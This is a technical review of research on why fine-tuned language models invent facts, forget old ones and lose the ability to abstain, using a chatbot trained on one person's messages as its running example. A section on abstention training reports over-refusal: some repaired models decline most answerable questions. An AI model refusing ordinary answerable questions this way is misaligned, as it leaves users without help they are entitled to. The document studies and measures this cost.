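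The first test used this split on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Kang and colleagues counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct answer a probability below about 70%. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. In the other, the correct answer to an unfamiliar question was always B or C. The adapter trained on each set favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first adapter's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

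The second test used TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. A question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of twelve sampled answers from the base model were wrong. The adapters differed only in how the researchers labelled the training questions:

| Labels in the training data | What the adapter did as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| True answers throughout | Gave more and more wrong answers |
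| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | Abstained more and more |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | Abstained without regard to familiarity |

The adapter with random labels was trained on "I don't know" just as often as the adapter that learned to abstain selectively, so training on the phrase alone doesn't teach a model when to use it. The labels have to match a difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions that the model can already detect.

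These results partly answer the objection about adapters, because Kang and colleagues used LoRA and still found imitation. However, their learning rate was a hundredth of Pletenev and colleagues'. Blind guessing helps in training only while the model has not memorised the individual answers, so the theory doesn't predict how much of the guessing remains after an adapter has been trained on Ines's messages twenty times. An adapter trained on ten facts that answered "Alençon" thousands of times does seem to be guessing blindly, at least after very short training.

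Kang and colleagues also checked whether the same default appears under reinforcement learning, where the best response to an unfamiliar question depends on the scoring. In one version, a correct answer scored +2, and a wrong answer or an abstention scored −3. A random guess among four options scores ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 3 = −1.75 on average, which beats −3, and the model learned to guess at random on unfamiliar questions. In the other version, abstaining scored 0, so guessing scores better on average only if the chance of being right is above 60%, and the model learned to abstain. This second version is close to a scoring rule that Goldberg had suggested. He had also warned that reinforcement learning cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it. Kang and colleagues dealt with this by first training the TriviaQA model to say it 40% of the time.

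### Biographies of little-known people

A biography is harder to fix by relabelling, because the ideal answer keeps the facts the model has learned and leaves out the rest. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 104,539 requests of the form "Write a biography for" followed by a name, each with the first sentence of the person's Wikipedia entry as the target. They did the same for the plots of 10,000 books and films. FActScore, an automated checker, then split each new response into single claims and classified each as true or false.

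The researchers continued training some models by reinforcement learning, with +2 for a true claim and −3 for a false one. Checking every claim during training would have been slow and expensive, so a second model, called a reward model, estimated the score. Reward models also have to guess when they score unfamiliar claims. The researchers trained one on answers written by GPT-3.5, a stronger model. Many of those answers contained true claims that Llama 2 could not verify, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. They trained another on Llama 2's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and it learned to give such claims low scores.

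| Training | True claims, biographies | True claims, plots |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences only | 47% | 45% |
| Then reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Then reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The last model produced at least as many true claims as the model trained only on Wikipedia sentences and far fewer false ones, so its score did not come from making fewer claims of every kind. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the Wikipedia-only model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The last model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right.

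Even so, more than a third of the claims in its biographies were false, compared with only a fifth in its plots. The method also wouldn't transfer easily to Ines, since somebody would have to check thousands of claims about her against her messages to train the reward model. The link between the detail in the training answers and the detail in the inventions does carry over. A model trained to answer in full, specific sentences about people it knows nothing of will do the same when asked about someone new.

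### Overconfidence begins with the first people learned

According to the imitation argument, models start inventing facts during fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a form of this invention earlier, in a model that had never seen a question-and-answer pair.

The researchers created 64,000 fictional people, each with a unique name, a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a home city. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates, such as "... is a native of Shanghai", and the researchers trained the model on only 20 of them for any one person. They used the other five to test whether the model had learned the fact or only the wording it was trained on. The model was tiny by current standards, with 44 million parameters, and they trained it from scratch on only these biographies.

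Because the researchers had generated the data, they could calculate the lowest average loss possible for a model that has no information about any individual. The best such model gives each university a probability equal to its overall frequency, so its average loss is the entropy of that distribution, −Σ p ln p. With 200 equally common universities (an illustrative number), that is ln 200, or 5.3. A lower loss means that the model has some information about the person, and a higher loss means that it concentrates probability on wrong answers. For example, putting 90% on one arbitrary university and spreading the rest evenly would raise the average loss for a stranger to about 7.6.

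Learning went through three phases. In a very short first phase, the model picked up the overall frequencies. Its loss then stayed at the level expected without knowledge of individual people, for a long stretch that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this plateau, the model developed the internal connections that carry information from a person's name to the position where it must predict the attribute. It began to learn who had studied where only after the plateau.

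Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. During the plateau, its predictions for them were about as good as possible, since it gave each university a probability that matched how common it was. Shortly after the plateau ended, as the model began to learn facts about the people in its data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the no-knowledge level because it was now confidently assigning them universities. In this experiment, overconfidence about unseen people came with learning about individuals, without any training examples of answering unanswerable questions.

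The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned about. Its top answer had a lower probability on average, and its predictions were more spread out. In principle, it could use that difference to decide when to abstain, but the experiment gave it no way to do so because every biography it saw was complete.

Fine-tuning on new people then made performance on the original 64,000 collapse within a few hundred steps, mostly in the first hundred or so. By then the model had learned very little about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more of them. Even when the loss had risen close to the no-knowledge level, the model still answered some questions about the original people correctly, so some of the old knowledge had survived. With longer training, the model did learn about the new people.

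Replaying biographies of the original people alongside the new ones reduced the final loss and helped the model recover, but it didn't prevent the initial drop. There was no such drop when the researchers fine-tuned on people who had appeared only rarely in the model's earlier training, and accuracy on 120,000 such people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that half-known facts are much safer to train on than unknown ones.

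Zucchet and colleagues tested whether the collapse came from changes in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words contribute to the next one. Attention to the names barely changed during fine-tuning. A much simpler network without attention, trained to match 8,192 keys to values, showed the same rapid forgetting, which suggests that new associations overwrite old ones. The stable attention seems to conflict with the results of Dang and colleagues, who observed weaker attention to names after training on unknown people. Part of the difference they measured may arise because their comparison model was trained on known people, which strengthens attention to names. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* directly tests whether interference or imitation causes models to forget facts, as the next section describes.

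### Signals for known and unknown names

Kang and colleagues' adapter could abstain on the right questions only because a signal inside the model distinguished them from the others. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

They asked the base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers discarded the names in between. They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name, that is, the list of numbers the model has computed for that token at a given layer. A tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary, each with a strength. For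 each direction, the researchers calculated

separation score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

and the reverse for directions that mark unknown names. They kept the directions whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest, so that a direction which worked only for basketball players would lose out. The best ones appeared in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

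To find out whether the signals affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues moved to the chat version of the model, which its developers had trained to decline questions it can't answer. They changed the hidden state x while the model read a question:

x_new = x + αd

where d is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. They used 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction to the 2-billion-parameter model made it decline almost all of them. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights reduced them a great deal. In one case the normal model declined a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but with the known-name direction added it invented an answer. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also large, at about twice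 the size of the hidden state itself, so they show that the direction can control refusal more clearly than how much it normally does so.

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Chat training apparently linked refusal to this existing signal. Further training can presumably break that link, and training an adapter on ten facts may be enough.

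In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, refusal seems to be the default. Features that promote an "I can't answer" reply are active for nearly any question it receives as an assistant, and features for familiar names suppress these refusal features. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds that it has no record of him. Artificially strengthening the familiar-name features makes it name a sport, sometimes chess.

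This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model names a famous one that he didn't write. Features for familiar names are weakly active in this case, and suppressing them strongly enough makes the model refuse again. These interventions, too, must be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and they probably capture only part of the mechanism.

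Adapter training could make Ines's name familiar to the model, as Karpathy's is. Before training, the model doesn't recognize her name and might well refuse a question about her brother. After training on thousands of messages, it does recognize her name. If that alone is enough to prevent a refusal, the model would try to answer every question about her, including those she never gave the answer to. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why a model might invent facts about Ines more readily than about a complete stranger.

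A signal tied to the whole question would avoid that problem. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state) separated questions a model could answer from questions it always got wrong, before the model generated any tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B the probe had an AUC of 0.953, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen known question above a randomly chosen unknown one 95% of the time (chance is 50%). Question length alone gave an AUC of at most 0.58, and the popularity of the subject at most 0.60, so the probe was not just detecting obscure names. The AUC was lower for two newer and larger models, at 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. The test excluded questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time, which would be harder to classify.

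### Does fine-tuning weaken the signals?

If fine-tuning destroyed these signals, the model would have to relearn which questions it can't answer, but if it only broke the link between the signals and refusal, a small repair might be enough. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested which of these happens in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, using LoRA in one version and full fine-tuning in another. Afterwards, the model was much less likely to decline questions it should have declined.

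Shi and colleagues then trained linear probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, a collection built around false premises. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model's hidden states worked well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked unadjusted on the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning had left the signal in much the same form. They concluded that fine-tuning damages only the model's ability to express awareness of its limits, not the awareness itself.

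As further evidence, they report that refusals returned after just 60 weight updates on examples of declining to answer. This is weaker support than the probes, because a model can learn to decline every question just as quickly, even if it can't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

A probe may pick up something odd in the wording of questions with false premises, but "What is her brother's name?", asked about Ines, is an ordinary question. HotpotQA training also doesn't make one unfamiliar person familiar. Confirming or rejecting the conjecture about Ines's name would require measuring the known-name and unknown-name signals before and after an adapter learns about a single person, and there appears to be no published test that does this.

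### Training a model to abstain

Several methods try to restore a model's tendency to decline questions it can't answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes R-Tuning, which, much like Kang and colleagues' relabelling, sorts training questions by whether the model can already answer them and trains it to express uncertainty on those it can't. IDK-Tuning and SEAL instead add a special refusal token to the vocabulary and train the model to shift probability to it when its prediction conflicts with its knowledge. Because the choice between answering and declining then depends on a single token, increasing refusals also tends to reduce the number of correct answers.

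*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* proposes scoring how well the model knows each fact and using the score to set how strongly that example affects the weights. On questions like those in training, accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and the model expressed uncertainty better on questions it couldn't answer.

With all these methods, the model either declines questions about facts it didn't know before training or learns those facts less strongly. R-Tuning would therefore make Ines's chatbot as unsure about Leeds as about her brother. To avoid this, the developer would have to sort the questions by whether Ines's messages contain the answer.

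The other cost is needless refusal. Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" labels already cost some correct answers, and Shi and colleagues' results show how much worse it can get, although their main score hides it. That score is F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. They also report the gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions. If the test contains equal numbers of both, and u and a are the two refusal rates, then

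F1 = 2u / (1 + u + a) and gap = u − a

A model that declines every question has u = a = 1 and still gets an F1 of 67%. Solving the two equations for u and a gives the approximate refusal rates below for a test that asks about nonexistent concepts. Of the tests, this one is the closest to asking about a nonexistent brother. All the models had first been fine-tuned on HotpotQA. DPO and ORPO train a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

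| Repair after fine-tuning | F1 | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 24% | 10% | 30.7% |
| R-Tuning | 68% | 98% | 89% | 27.1% |
| DPO | 70% | 98% | 83% | 29.0% |
| ORPO | 70% | 89% | 65% | 29.6% |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 72% | 82% | 46% | 30.3% |

R-Tuning nearly doubled the F1 score, but the model declined nine in ten questions it should have answered. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell by less than four points, so it seems to have learned to decline only questions of a certain kind. Goldberg had called this a weak substitute for declining when the model doesn't know the answer.

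Shi and colleagues' own method keeps most of the fine-tuned weights. In the layers that fine-tuning changed most, it restores the earlier values of neurons that matter a lot for declining questions properly and little for the new task. A small correction then makes these neurons work with those that remain changed. The method preserved almost all the accuracy on HotpotQA and gave the widest gap between justified and needless refusals, but the model still declined nearly half of the answerable questions about concepts.

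A developer who wants Ines's chatbot to decline the question about her brother would therefore need two sets of examples with similar wording. One would ask about things she never mentioned, with replies that say so, and the other would ask about relatives, allergies and addresses that do appear in her messages. Without the second set, the adapter could learn to decline every question about family instead of distinguishing facts it has learned about Ines from facts it has not seen. Zucchet and colleagues measured a confidence gap between people the model had seen and people it had not, but a missing fact about a familiar person may produce a weaker signal.

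## How a new fact damages a similar old one

Training a chatbot to decline the question about Ines Falk's brother does not restore its forgotten answer to the question about *Middlemarch*. Gekhman and colleagues had shown that such losses grow as a model learns facts it did not know before, but not how learning one fact makes a model forget another. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the new and old names are.

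### When the loss sets in

Kaplan and colleagues updated all the weights of Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They sorted facts with SliCK and kept only those a model always or never got right. The questions covered the country a place is in, a country's capital, and a creative work's language or country of origin. They trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts they had held back.

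The smallest model learned the question format in one or two passes through the data, and its accuracy on the held-back facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and accuracy fell to 78%. When trained without the unknown facts, it ended at 96%. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points lower than when they were trained only on known facts.

Accuracy fell more on less firmly known facts. On facts the smallest model had answered correctly under some prompts but not others, it fell from about 64% to 43%. Filtering out new facts doesn't protect all the old ones. Training on known facts alone kept this accuracy at about 60%, but on facts the model could barely produce, accuracy dropped from around 16% to below 5%, compared with 14% after training on the mixture with unknown facts.

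### Invented cities and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes of the harm that new facts do to old ones. If the model imitates training examples that always supply an answer, new facts should do similar harm whatever the names in them look like. If the model lacks capacity, the harm should spread widely and grow with the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with old ones that the model stores in a similar form, the harm should depend on how closely the new facts resemble the old ones.

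To separate these, the researchers taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model which country each of many invented places was in. Half of the runs used names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other half used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both halves used the same question, set of countries and training procedure, with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 new facts. The model learned every new fact in every run.

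After training on a million places with name-like labels, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak. When the labels were identifiers instead, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size. The answers made little difference. At a million facts, accuracy fell by 38 to 41 points whether the researchers paired the name-like places with real countries, invented countries or random strings.

The researchers also made two intermediate sets of names by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the base model's hidden states for each kind of name were to those for real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

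| New names | Cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rose with similarity, which the researchers had measured before training. The people and places in Ines's messages all have ordinary names, so they belong in the bottom row.

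Lack of capacity is a poor explanation here. Storing a million answers, each one of about 200 countries, takes less than 8 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a capacity of 2 to 4 bits per weight, which is at least 3 billion bits for a model of this size. The paper's own experiments show that capacity does matter close to the limit. A model with 6 million parameters, already trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, while one trained on 20 tokens per parameter could.

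The result does not rule out imitation as the cause of *invented* facts. Kaplan and colleagues count only forgotten facts as hallucinations. Their test contains no questions like the one about Ines's brother, which are the kind the imitation argument mainly concerns. A model that has learned a million identifiers with little forgetting might still confidently name a country for an identifier it has never seen. Identifiers are also easy to tell apart from real names, so a habit of guessing learned from them might never show up in questions about Milan.

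### How the damage travels

Kaplan and colleagues explain why overlap matters by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a single matrix that maps names to answers. Their derivation has four steps.

1. The model represents each name x by a list of numbers, its key k_x, and each answer y by a direction u_y. The matrix is a sum over the stored facts, where f(x) is the correct answer for x:

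   W = Σ u_f(x) k_xᵀ

   The score of answer y for name x is s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

2. The developer trains the model on a new fact, with name j and answer a. The scores determine a probability p_y for each answer, and the loss is −log p_a. Its slope with respect to each score is p_y, minus 1 for the correct answer. One training step of size η therefore changes the matrix by

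   ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_jᵀ

   where ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step adds the correct answer and subtracts what the model expected.

3. Somebody now asks about an old name h. The step has changed the score of answer y for this name by

   u_yᵀ ΔW k_h = η × u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) × k_jᵀk_h

   The last factor is the overlap between the new key and the old one. If both keys have length 1, it is their cosine.

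4. The model forgets the old fact if the change lifts another answer above the correct one.

As a two-dimensional example of these steps, let Italy be the direction (1, 0), Greece be (0, 1), and Milan's key be (1, 0). If "Milan is in Italy" is the only stored fact, Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. Bergadena's key is (0.8, 0.6), so its overlap with Milan's is 0.8. Before training, Bergadena therefore scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, which gives probabilities of 69% and 31%.

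The new fact puts Bergadena in Greece, so u_a − ū = (0, 1) − (0.69, 0.31) = (−0.69, 0.69). Take one step with η = 1, which is far larger than in practice. Bergadena now scores 0.11 for Italy and 0.69 for Greece, so the model has learned the fact. Milan receives 0.8 of the same push, or 0.55. Its score for Italy drops to 0.45, its score for Greece rises to 0.55, and the model now places Milan in Greece. The same step does less harm when the new name overlaps less with Milan:

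| New name placed in Greece | Overlap with Milan | Milan's score for Italy | Milan's score for Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergadena | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| A partly disguised name | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| An unrelated identifier | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When there are many new facts, their pushes point towards different countries and partly cancel. The typical size of what remains is proportional to η√(S/d), where S is the sum of the squared overlaps with the old key and d is the number of dimensions. If m is the lead that the correct answer had before fine-tuning, then

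chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

where g is a decreasing function. A hundred times as many new facts, with the same overlaps, makes the leftover push ten times as large. Facts with a small lead go first, which fits the heavier losses among facts that the model knew less firmly.

Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. Even that prediction fails if the measured cosines are used unadjusted. A million identifiers with a cosine of 0.45 give an S of about 200,000, and 10,000 invented names with a cosine of 0.71 give about 5,000, yet the names did more damage. Presumably much of the 0.45 is common to any text in this question format, and only similarity beyond that does harm. The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but they change during training. In a middle layer, the hidden states for the held-back cities drifted by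 about 5% in training on identifiers and about 11% in training on invented names.

### Facts that are hidden for a while

Overlap between names explains Milan better than *Middlemarch*, since a Victorian novel has little in common with Ines's flat. A related theory deals with what all questions share. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, split each key into a common part and an individual part:

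k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is the same for every fact, e differs between facts, and α sets the strength of the common part. Any two keys then overlap by about α, so each step on a new fact moves the hidden states of all the old ones in the same direction. If the new answers cover the same range as the old ones, these movements largely cancel out. That would explain why a cosine of 0.45 did little harm in the identifier test, where the countries were balanced. If the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, every old fact shifts towards that part.

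Palit and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on two groups of invented people, where each group's answers came from its own list. They then taught it new people whose answers came from the second group's list. The model's recall of the first group collapsed before it had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although the first group never reappeared in training, and afterwards declined slowly. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the model's scores, only the slow decline remained.

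The recovery depends on normalization, in which the model rescales each hidden state to a standard length. With normalization, a large common shift shrinks the part of the state that identifies an individual fact. This helps at first, because those parts point to wrong answers for the new people. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes, and further training on the same facts reduces it.

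Palit and colleagues saw the same collapse and recovery when they taught facts about invented people to OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ordinary text. When they taught it the makers of real products instead, the old facts did not come back even after the model had learned every new one. A product's type gives a hint about its maker, so the common shift stayed useful. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts but lowered recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

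A temporary shift may also explain why Pletenev and colleagues' adapter kept answering "Alençon" after learning ten facts but gave varied answers again after a hundred. Its training stopped after about ten updates, and Palit and colleagues found that a higher learning rate deepens the collapse.

A fact can also seem lost when only the form of the model's answer has changed. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on medical exam questions with explained answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, but the adapter made little difference on a sample of the same questions in multiple-choice form. Of 300 questions that the model got right before training and was marked wrong on afterwards, 77% had answers that were merely too long or in the wrong format. When shown four solved examples, the model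 answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

Kaplan and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because they trained and tested on short answers in the same format. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than open ones, since the model only has to select the answer. Still, a developer whose chatbot starts getting a question about George Eliot wrong should repeat it with a few solved examples before concluding that the fact is lost.

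### Holding the old answers in place

If new facts do their damage by shifting the scores of old answers, a penalty on such shifts should help. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model restrains the later one. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy as the "teacher", and continued training on known and unknown facts with the loss

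L = L_task + λ × KL(teacher, student)

L_task is the usual next-token loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's and is zero when they match. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a value of 1 worked best overall. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
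|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95% | 81.4% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation kept accuracy on old facts within about two points of its 93% peak and lowered accuracy on new ones by barely one point. In the two larger models, it ended two to three points below training on known facts alone. The penalty does not need to cover the whole vocabulary. In the test with 10,000 invented names, accuracy on old facts fell about 3 points when Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. With 76 random tokens, it fell about 10 points, no better than standard fine-tuning. The benefit seems to come from preserving the balance between plausible answers,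 such as Italy and Greece.

Training only the attention layers is a form of selective freezing, since all the other weights stay fixed. It protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, so it has the same drawback as early stopping. The evidence on how much to freeze is slightly inconsistent. According to an appendix, freezing everything outside the attention block was not enough, and training had to be limited to a single matrix within the block. In the published figures, however, both approaches protected old facts about equally well.

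In the opposite experiment, Kaplan and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward layers, the other main part of the network. Accuracy on old facts fell to 78.2%, almost exactly as in standard fine-tuning, so the damage does not require changes to the attention weights. Attention could still shift because its inputs change, which would be consistent with Dang and colleagues' finding that models pay less attention to the name in a question after learning unknown facts.

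The two LoRA rows matter most to developers who train adapters. LoRA forgot somewhat less than standard fine-tuning, but it still lost 10 to 12 points from the peak, and the smaller adapter lost more than the larger one. Large steps probably did not cause the forgetting, because these runs used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, which is low for LoRA by Thinking Machines' estimate. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning when they trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text. They too used one low rate for both methods, which may have disadvantaged LoRA.

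An adapter makes one repair convenient, because switching it off restores the base model, which can then serve as the teacher. Chen and colleagues did this on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, penalising the adapted model when its predictions differed from the base model's. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 44% to 52%, recovering about a third of what it had lost. Qwen2.5-7B recovered almost nothing on the same test. Training on the passages as ordinary text left Llama at 33%, below the 44% it scored without any repair.

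The model can also write the passages itself. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a text and let it write freely. They then trained it on Verilog, a hardware description language, while penalizing changes to its predictions on the text it had written. This almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of science and general knowledge, without access to the original training data.

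Kaplan and colleagues' evidence from more realistic training data is weaker than their main result. They fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, and tested it on 229 facts it had recalled well before fine-tuning. They also used a judge model to compare the fine-tuned model's responses to 200 instructions against reference answers.

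| Training on Alpaca | Old facts correct at the end | Responses the judge preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Under standard fine-tuning, accuracy on old facts peaked at 86.9% midway through training, and Kaplan and colleagues report a fall of 7.4 points from that peak. The fall from the starting accuracy was 2.6 points, or six questions. By the end, the model trained with self-distillation answered 13 more questions correctly than the one trained with standard fine-tuning. The differences in the judge's preferences are less certain because the untrained model's score varied by two points between evaluations.

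The choice of training examples can also protect some old facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examined how well a model remembered the identifiers of terms from a biological vocabulary, and found that terms included in the fine-tuning data were 90% less likely to degrade than terms left out. A developer can therefore protect a list of important facts by training on them again, but can't protect everything the model knows this way because nobody can list it all.

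The wording of later examples also matters for a chatbot that learns from Ines's new messages every month. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, merging a rank-16 adapter into the model after each. When they trained every fact as a bare statement in two formats, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46%.

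In a further experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, varying the examples used for later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while varying the examples for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. Forcing successive adapters to read from more separate directions in their inputs did not help noticeably, but those directions hardly overlapped to begin with. Some apparently lost facts left traces in the model. When it failed every question about a fact trained as a bare statement, it typically kept 69% of the increase in the statement's log-probability that training had produced.

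### New answers in unrelated contexts

After learning a new fact, a model can also start using its answer in unrelated contexts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text ended in one of twelve keywords, all colours, places, jobs or foods. After learning a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

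The researchers measured this spill with a ratio:

priming score = average of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before)

The score is the factor by which a keyword's probability rises after training on a text, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. For a text about a colour, the prompts were about other colours. The keyword's probability rose much less on prompts with a different theme, such as countries or jobs. A ratio can exaggerate the practical effect, because a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a score of 100 and remains rare. In some cases, though, the keyword displaced an answer that the model had previously given with high confidence.

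A keyword usually spread to other prompts if, before training, the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand at the end of its text. Above that level, it rarely spread. The pattern was visible after the text had appeared three times, even when it appeared only once in every 20 batches. "Leeds" may well fall below the threshold in a message that could have named any town, and Ines mentions it a dozen times. The chatbot could then wrongly give Leeds as the home of friends whose addresses she never mentioned.

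Sun and colleagues could not explain the mechanism. The common shift towards new answers that Palit and colleagues describe would produce a similar effect, but neither group tested that connection.

Two changes to training reduced this priming. The first rewrote the text to lead up to the surprising word through intermediate ideas. In the worst cases, this cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. The second discarded the largest 8% of the weight updates, which cut the score in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% while the model still retained the text. The researchers had expected the largest updates to be the ones worth keeping.

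Sun and colleagues also put the same texts in the prompt without training on them. The link between surprise and spill was then much weaker, though still visible for some keywords, such as "electrician". Unlike spill from training, which stays in the weights, any spill from a prompt ends when the text is removed.

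## How many facts an adapter can hold

Interference between new and old facts can explain why Ines Falk's chatbot lost George Eliot, but not why it answered "Sheffield" when she had written Leeds in a dozen messages. The adapter may have had no room for the fact, or plenty of room but too little training to produce it reliably. Most of the measurements suggest too little training.

### Storage measured in bits

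Ordinary text is a poor test of storage, because a model can predict much of a sentence from its general knowledge of the language. Tan and colleagues therefore trained adapters on unpredictable sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a set of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, since 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

If a model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), a compression program using the model's predictions needs −log₂ p(x) bits to write x down. Any saving below 704 bits must come from what the adapter learned about that sequence:

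bits stored = max(0, 704 − c(x)), where c(x) = −log₂ p(x)

A sequence that the model recites with certainty scores 704 bits. Tan and colleagues summed the scores across the training set, repeated this with larger training sets, and took the highest total as the adapter's capacity. On 1,024 sequences from outside the training set, the models scored less than a quarter of a bit per sequence.

Most of the experiments used a base model with only 2.2 million parameters, which made very long training practical. The table gives the results after 256,000 updates.

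| Weights trained | Number | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

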